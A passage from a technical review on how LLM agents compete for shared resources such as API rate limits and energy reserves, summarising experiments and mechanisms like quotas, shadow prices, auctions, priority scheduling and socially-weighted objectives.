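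The experimenters varied three features of the history in the prompt. It could be a full transcript or a summary, it could contain the agent's payoffs or its regrets, and it could cover everyone's choices or only the agent's own. In the game with the bridge, the results included:

| Players | Average number using the bridge |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with full transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
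| GPT-4o with summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o with summary, regrets, everyone's choices | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o with summary, regrets, own choices only | 17.7 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| EXP3, a no-regret learning rule | 13.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

With the best format, the agents were closer to equilibrium than people or EXP3 were over the same 40 rounds. Summaries also brought the agents closer to equilibrium in the game without the bridge. On average, about 40% of agents used the less crowded route when given summaries, compared with about 15% when given full transcripts and 50% at equilibrium.

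Having the regrets in the prompt gave the agents a considerable advantage. To calculate them, the experimenters had to work out what each agent would have earned on every other route. Agents that share an API allowance rarely know how they would have done with a different choice.

Being closer to equilibrium is not always better for the group, as the bridge game shows. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) studied 100 simple learning programs in a similar network, where everyone has a cost of 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. The programs had no language model and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each option is. Their costs repeatedly fell suddenly toward the optimum and then drifted back up, without settling. When the programs learned quickly and only about the options they had used, their average cost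 was lower than at equilibrium.

This benefit is unlikely to last if a different person designs each program. When all the other programs used a learning rate of 0.6, which was about the best for the group, a single designer did best with a rate of about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues found that designers who choose in their own interest end up with different rates and do little or no better than the ordinary equilibrium.

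### Overload compared with random choice

Two studies use a random rule, rather than an equilibrium, as the baseline for agents' behavior. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents each decide, in every round, whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and total demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

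With four agents and a capacity of two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to request the resource, this would have happened in 31% of rounds. With three agents and a capacity of one, it would happen in 26% of rounds if each agent made a request with probability 1/3.

The study can't show that model size caused the difference, because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how the experimenters added randomness. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25% when all agents were prompted to be cautious to 89% when all were prompted to be optimistic. The larger models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best current ones.

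Frequent overload also doesn't prove that the agents were far from equilibrium. Suppose three of the four agents make requests when the capacity is two. Each of the three loses a point, but if one held back, demand would fall to two and that agent would still lose a point, so this is a pure equilibrium with overload in every round. In another equilibrium, each agent makes a request with a probability of about 0.65, which produces overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was close to this.

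The coin-flip rule, however, is not an equilibrium. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that makes a request wins half the time, while one that holds back wins only one time in eight. Mori and Johnson chose this benchmark because they were interested in safety, not individual scores. Their agents overloaded a resource more often than agents flipping coins would, but the scoring rule gave them an incentive to make requests more often.

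Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used the same scoring rule with seven agents running on very small language models (124 to 410 million parameters). Each model predicted the next number in a series of past demands, and a program turned the prediction into a probability of making a request. Some agents also adjusted how closely they followed their model.

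The results depended on capacity divided by the number of agents. When this ratio was below about 0.5, agents that made independent random choices caused the least overload. When it was above about 0.6, a mix of different models that adapted caused almost no overload. In the most elaborate version, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a lone agent. A group of three fits within a capacity of five but exceeds a capacity of two.

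A low overload rate does not necessarily mean efficient use. In that version, average demand stayed at three to four even when capacity was higher, so some capacity went unused. The program also made the final decisions and controlled how groups formed, so the results depend more on its rules than on the language models' reasoning. Based on these results, the ratio of capacity to agents seems worth checking before deployment, but the threshold of 0.5 may not apply to larger models.

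### A reserve that agents run down

When a resource carries over between rounds, agents also have to consider later rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four copies of one model that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. By day, each agent could store surplus energy in its own battery or add it to the reserve. At night, it could reduce its use, draw on its battery and request the rest from the reserve. If the reserve ran short, the agents had to buy energy from the grid.

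The reserve could hold 60 units and started half full. Like the fish stock in the previous section, it regrew by an amount that depended on how much was left. Growth was fastest at half capacity and stopped when the reserve was empty. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running. The prompt included a statement that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce what the group had later, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

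Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the agents' needs the same and varied how fast the reserve regrew. They measured depletion by the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half capacity on average, as a share of that level. The columns in this table give demand as a multiple of the fastest possible regrowth:

| Agents | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
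| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated equilibrium, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated equilibrium, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet their energy needs, and ran it down when it could not. At the highest level of scarcity, 29 of 30 runs left it practically empty. In these runs, agents bought more than 90% of their grid energy in the second half, so they themselves paid for their earlier use of the reserve.

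The last two rows show the results for purely self-interested agents. At equilibrium, these agents preserve the reserve at every level of scarcity if they value service in the next round 95% as much as service now. The language-model agents did worse than this equilibrium, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. In the fishery model, by contrast, even patient agents overfish at equilibrium.

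Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated this benchmark only for agents that always contribute, save and request fixed proportions, and they accepted a solution as an equilibrium if their search found no way for an agent to gain more than about 5%. They also calculated one equilibrium for each setting, rather than the worst one. Other equilibria may exist in which patient agents drain the reserve because everyone else does, and a price-of-anarchy bound would have to cover those too.

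More reasoning helped only one of the models. When scarcity was highest, it reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10. Grok's gap hardly changed, and GPT's rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

All three models got results similar to those of self-interested agents with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. This may mean that the models plan poorly, but they also did not know how long a run would last and may have expected it to end soon. Even a perfectly patient agent would have had a selfish reason to use the reserve if it expected only about ten more rounds. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

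## How quotas, prices and priorities change the guarantee

Operators can't count on agents to restrain themselves, but they can divide the shared pool, charge for it or decide whose requests go first. Each of these changes restores some of the premises that fail when agents use up a resource, but each also has a drawback.

### Separate quotas

Anthropic lets an organization cap the usage of its workspaces, which are subdivisions with their own API keys. In one example, an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute caps a workspace at 30,000. This leaves at least 10,000 for the other workspaces, which can also use any of the 30,000 that the capped workspace doesn't. But the cap doesn't protect the capped workspace, because the others could still use all 40,000.

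If every workspace has a cap and the caps add up to no more than the organization's limit, one team's traffic no longer affects another's, and a team runs out of its allowance only through its own use. Dividing a fixed budget has the same effect. If the ten identical agents that used up 99% of the budget on the first day each had a tenth of it, they would spend at the planner's rate of 19% a day, and the loss would disappear.

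Equal quotas don't help when agents' tasks differ in value. The agent whose tasks were worth ten times as much as those of nine others got 10 of the 100 units without quotas and would still get 10 with them.

Quotas can also leave capacity idle. Suppose two teams share 100 units per period, and each independently needs either 40 or 80 with equal chance. A common pool serves 80 units when both need 40 and 100 otherwise, or 95 on average. An even split never gives a team more than 50, so it serves 90 on average. Now suppose a bug makes one team request 1,000 units while the other needs 40. If the pool divides supply in proportion to requests, the second team gets 100 × 40/1,040, or about 4 units, whereas the even split gives it the full 40.

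| Rule | Average served in normal periods | Second team's supply during the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 95 | 4 |
| Even split | 90 | 40 |
| Common pool, each team capped at 80 | 95 | 33 |
| 50 guaranteed to each team, unused units lent | 95 | 40 |

If the faulty requests are worth nothing, the even split beats the uncapped pool only when such bugs affect more than about one period in nine. A cap of 80 gives most of the protection without restricting either team in normal periods, when neither needs more than 80. Anthropic permits caps like this, since workspace limits may add up to more than the organization's limit.

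### Lending unused shares

The last row of the table combines the advantages of pooling and splitting. Lending works well when an allowance refills, because the lender has its full share again in the next period. With a fixed monthly budget, the lender can't use on the twentieth a unit it lent on the tenth, so lending brings back the problem that splitting solved.

In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that divides an API allowance by priority and by customer and lends out idle shares. They tested it on a mock API that accepted 60 requests per second. Six customers fell into three priority classes, and the lower-priority classes had more jobs running at once. The fairness index below is 1 when every customer gets the same fraction of its intended share.

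| Method | Successful requests per second | Rate for the top priority class | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retry independently | 55.5 | 7.9 | 0.60 |
| Fixed slices | 35.4 | 7.9 | 0.67 |
| Gate with lending | 49.6 | 21.3 | 0.89 |

The fixed slices reduced throughput by over a third. Part of that loss came from LiteLLM, the gateway the slices ran through, which also slows traffic in other ways. The gate reduced throughput by about 10% by putting important work first. The comparison used a mock API that didn't count refused requests toward the limit. OpenAI does count them, so the gate is probably more useful there than the comparison suggests.

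The gate also handles the conflict between customers with long prompts and customers with short ones. It measures each customer's use as a share of the token limit or of the request limit, whichever share is larger. In one test, one customer sent 800-token prompts and two sent 80-token prompts. When all three retried independently, the customer with long prompts took 1.76 times its fair share, and the other two got about half of theirs. With the gate, the customer with long prompts got 0.99 of its fair share, and the other two got about 0.80 of theirs.

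All this holds only if the limits are known and fixed and no traffic bypasses the gate. Anthropic's ramp limits change with recent use, so they don't meet the first condition.

### Shadow prices

Prices can reflect what each unit of a resource is worth, while quotas divide the resource without considering it. In the waiting model, agents queued for endpoint A, where an answer was worth 2, and ignored endpoint B, where it was worth 1. The shadow price of A is how much the best possible total would rise if A could take one more call per minute. That call would let one agent move from B to A, raising the value of its answer from 1 to 2, so the shadow price is 1.

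Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that if agents pay the shadow price of every resource they use, the planner's optimum becomes an equilibrium in which nobody waits. With a charge of 1, an answer from A is worth a net 1, the same as an answer from B, so no agent has a reason to queue. If half the agents use each endpoint, the total is 3 per minute instead of 2. The charge makes each agent account for the loss it causes by displacing another, which the agent had previously ignored.

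The gain is largest when agents' work differs in value. When 1,000 routine agents queued alongside ten urgent ones, the planner's total value was 50.5 times the agents' total. Any price above 1 and below 100 per call would keep the routine agents away and leave all ten calls per minute to the urgent agents, which is optimal.

In the example with two endpoints, the price has to be more precise. At exactly 1, agents are indifferent, so all of them using B is also an equilibrium, with a total of only 2. At 1.01, B is better and they all use it. At 0.99, agents fill A, wait there for a hundredth of a minute, and earn a total of 2.99. An operator who is unsure of the right price should therefore set it slightly too low.

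To calculate shadow prices, a designer needs to know what each activity is worth, how long it takes, what it consumes, how fast each resource arrives and how many agents of each type there are. These inputs change over the day. If the mass of agents in the example fell from 2 to 0.9, A would have room for everyone and the right price would be zero. If the price stayed at 1.01, everyone would choose B and the total would be halved.

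*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) studies designs that use a forecast of demand to alter the delays on a network's links instead of charging money. If all traffic has the same origin and destination, the design has an optimal equilibrium when the forecast is right, and the result worsens gradually as the forecast error grows, up to a chosen tolerance. The paper shows that this does not extend to networks with several origins and destinations.

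Agents don't necessarily benefit from prices. In the example, the agents keep 2 of the total of 3, and the operator collects 1. Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that identical agents never keep more, after paying, than they would have earned without prices. What the agents pay doesn't matter if one company owns them all, since the charges can be entries in its own accounts. If the agents have separate owners, those owners have no reason to welcome the charges unless the operator returns the money.

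*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) derives a similar price for model servers that slow down under load. It adds a charge to each query's cost for the extra delay the query causes other jobs. With prices fixed, each type of job can choose its cheapest plan independently. Market prices have a different purpose. In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025), providers set their price per token to maximize profit, so there is no reason to expect that price to equal the shadow price.

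### Prices that follow the load

An operator who knows only the load and the capacity can still adjust a price by trial and error. Tampubolon, Ceribasic and Boche (2020), in *Resource-Aware Control via Dynamic Pricing for Congestion Game with Finite-Time Guarantees*, update the price of each resource after every round:

new price = max(0, (1 − α) · old price + β · (load − capacity))

The constant β sets how strongly the price reacts, and α makes old prices fade. If α is negligible, β is 0.1, and the load stays at 20 on a resource with capacity 14, the price rises by 0.6 per round. Agents learn with Hedge and count the price as part of the cost.

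Tampubolon and colleagues prove that the average excess over capacity shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the guaranteed limit on this excess is a tenth as large. This helps keep resources in the range where costs rise gently, which the classic bounds require.

However, the theorem allows rounds with spare capacity to offset overloaded rounds. A load that alternates between 0 and 28 meets a capacity limit of 14 on average. That may be acceptable for a token bucket large enough to absorb the bursts, but not for a server that fails at 15. Each agent also has a fixed amount of work, so prices can only move load between resources, not reduce demand for a single shared allowance.

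There is no guarantee about total cost either. In a simulation with ten agents and a capacity of 14 per link, prices reduced overload with little effect on delay. With a capacity of 11, some prices kept rising, agents chose the cheapest routes over the fastest ones, and delay increased significantly. Tampubolon and colleagues suggest treating a steadily rising price as a sign that the limit is too strict.

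### Auctions with private budgets

If agents have their own money, they can also set the price by bidding. An agent benefits from saving when its budget is private, unlike a common pool, because no other agent can drain it. Spending in one round still leaves the agent less for later rounds.

*Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) proves a bound for this case. In each round, agents bid for one item, which could be a call to a busy model, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The bound applies to liquid welfare, which counts each agent's value only up to its budget. An agent with a budget of 100 that gets calls worth 500 contributes 100.

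They compare each agent with what it would have earned by bidding the same fraction of its value in every round until its money ran out. Unlike ordinary regret, this comparison keeps track of what the agent has left. If the best such fraction would have earned at most γ times as much as the agent did, the optimal liquid welfare is at most

1 + √(1 + γ)

times the actual one, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many rounds. This form holds for γ up to 1.73, and for larger values the bound is roughly γ + 1/2. For agents with no regret, γ is 1 and the bound is about 2.41. Fikioris and Tardos also show that no bound below 2 is possible.

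The proof has two cases, depending on whether the agent would have exhausted its budget by paying up to one fixed fraction of each item's worth. If so, that limit on what it paid means it would have got good value for its money. If not, the budget does not constrain the agent, and an argument similar to the smoothness proof applies.

Small budgets weaken the guarantee. When values and rival bids can follow any pattern and an item is worth at most 1, the paper's algorithm achieves a γ equal to the number of rounds divided by the budget. The bound is about 2.9 if every agent's budget is half the number of rounds, and about 10.6 if it is a tenth.

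Liquid welfare can also rank outcomes differently from the total value of the work. Suppose two agents each have a budget of 100 for 1,000 rounds. Every call is worth 1 to the first agent and 0.1 to the second. If the first wins every call at a price of 0.1, the total value is 1,000 but the liquid welfare is 100. If the first wins 100 calls and the second wins the other 900, both measures equal 190. The bound therefore suits an operator who has set budgets according to how much each agent's work matters.

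In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bound exists even for agents without regret. Fikioris and Tardos cite an earlier example by Gaitonde and colleagues. Suppose two agents value every call at 1 and have budgets of 10 and 1,000. The poorer agent bids 1 in all 1,000 rounds and the richer one bids 0. The poorer agent wins every round for free, and the richer one can't gain by paying 1 for something worth 1. Liquid welfare is 10 instead of 1,000. In a first-price auction, the poorer agent would pay its own bids and run out of money after ten rounds.

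### Deciding which call goes first

A central queue can hold calls until the provider has room, so fewer agents fail because they called at the wrong moment. The operator then has to choose the order in which calls are served. Serving the oldest request first can reduce the capacity that self-interested agents need, but it doesn't account for how an agent's calls depend on one another.

Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De tried a different order in *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford University project. Their proxy gives priority to the session with the fewest unfinished calls, because a session can continue only when all the calls it is running in parallel have finished. Each session in their tests made 11 calls, including five in parallel and later three in parallel.

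With 30 sessions and artificially low limits, this cut the average session time by 18% to 35% compared with first come, first served. The slowest sessions improved much less. When requests were scarce and sessions started at regular intervals, the average fell from 729 seconds to 479, but the time within which 95% of sessions finished hardly changed (831 and 828 seconds).

With 200 sessions under OpenAI's actual limits, the scheduler cut the average time by 15% when sessions arrived in bursts. When they arrived a quarter of a second apart, queues stayed short and the scheduler raised the average from 94 seconds to 99. A scheduler of this kind is therefore worth having only if agents regularly compete for the limit.

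In one refinement, the proxy sent a smaller call when the next one was too large for the remaining token allowance. When tokens were scarce, this raised the average session time from 647 seconds to 932. The proxy overestimated token use by about 31% and kept skipping large calls that the rest of a session depended on.

Priority rules also change what agents can gain by acting strategically. If a rule gives new sessions top priority, an agent can always have top priority by opening a new session for every call. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) points out that treating calls equally can be unfair too, because delays add up across calls that depend on one another. An extra two seconds per call delays an agent with one call by two seconds and an agent with 30 consecutive calls by a minute.

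### Fixing part of the traffic

An operator can also assign some agents to a resource and let the rest choose, which game theorists call Stackelberg routing. In the earlier example of two endpoints with delays of x¹⁰ and 1, free choice makes the total delay 3.51 times the optimum. If the operator assigns 10% of the agents to the second endpoint, the ratio falls to 1.45. If it assigns 21%, the rest all choose the first endpoint and the outcome is optimal.

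*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) proves that steering self-driving cars lowers the price of anarchy on road networks of any layout, if delay is a straight-line function of traffic. *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* (ICML 2026), by Wang, Shen and colleagues, combines Stackelberg routing with a layout of parallel paths for AI agents. In their framework, the cost of using a model includes both its prediction error and congestion, and they prove that a constant bounds the price of anarchy.

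The parallel layout alone cannot guarantee this for every kind of delay, because the example above has only two parallel endpoints and its ratio grows without limit as the delay gets steeper. Fixing part of the traffic in that layout provides the guarantee. It also reduces crowding among agents with identical prompts, much as distinct numbers do. However, the operator has to know how many agents to assign, and some of those agents get a slower endpoint than they would have chosen.

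Wang and colleagues also argue that the bound limits the influence of any single misbehaving agent. An ordinary price-of-anarchy bound doesn't, because it assumes every agent responds to its own costs. An agent stuck in a retry loop may not, so an operator still needs a cap for such agents.

### Agents that weigh the group's welfare

A designer can build concern for others into agents' objectives instead of charging them for the harm they do. *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) models n agents that share a resource. Each unit of demand is worth 1 to the agent that makes it, and each unit above capacity causes the group a loss of β, split equally among all agents. With five agents and β = 1.6, an agent that takes one unit above capacity gains 1 − 1.6/5 = 0.68, while the group loses 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

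Mumcu and Yilmaz make each agent maximize a mixture of its own reward, with weight 1 − λ, and the group's average reward, with weight λ. Agents stop gaining from extra demand above capacity once λ reaches

(n − β) / (n − 1)

This is 0.85 for the five agents and 0.994 for 100 agents, so in a large group each agent has to set aside its own interest almost completely.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the rule with five small language models, running five agents at a time for 20 steps. Overload was frequent at low values of λ and dropped sharply near 0.85. When they raised β to 3 for one of the models, the drop moved to about 0.5, as the formula predicts. But the models only proposed possible demands, and a scoring formula chose among them. The tests therefore show that the rule works when agents follow it, but they don't show whether language models will follow it when told to. Mumcu and Yilmaz also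 assume identical agents and note that a late or inaccurate estimate of the group's welfare could weaken the effect.

The main objection is that one agent can gain by ignoring the rule. Suppose five agents share a capacity of 20 units and each takes 4. If one raises its demand to 14 and the others put enough weight on the group, they cut back to 1.5 units each to prevent overload. The agent that ignores the rule gains more when the others follow it more reliably. An operator who runs all the agents can impose the same weight on each, but agents from different owners would need a quota or a price that applies whether or not they cooperate.
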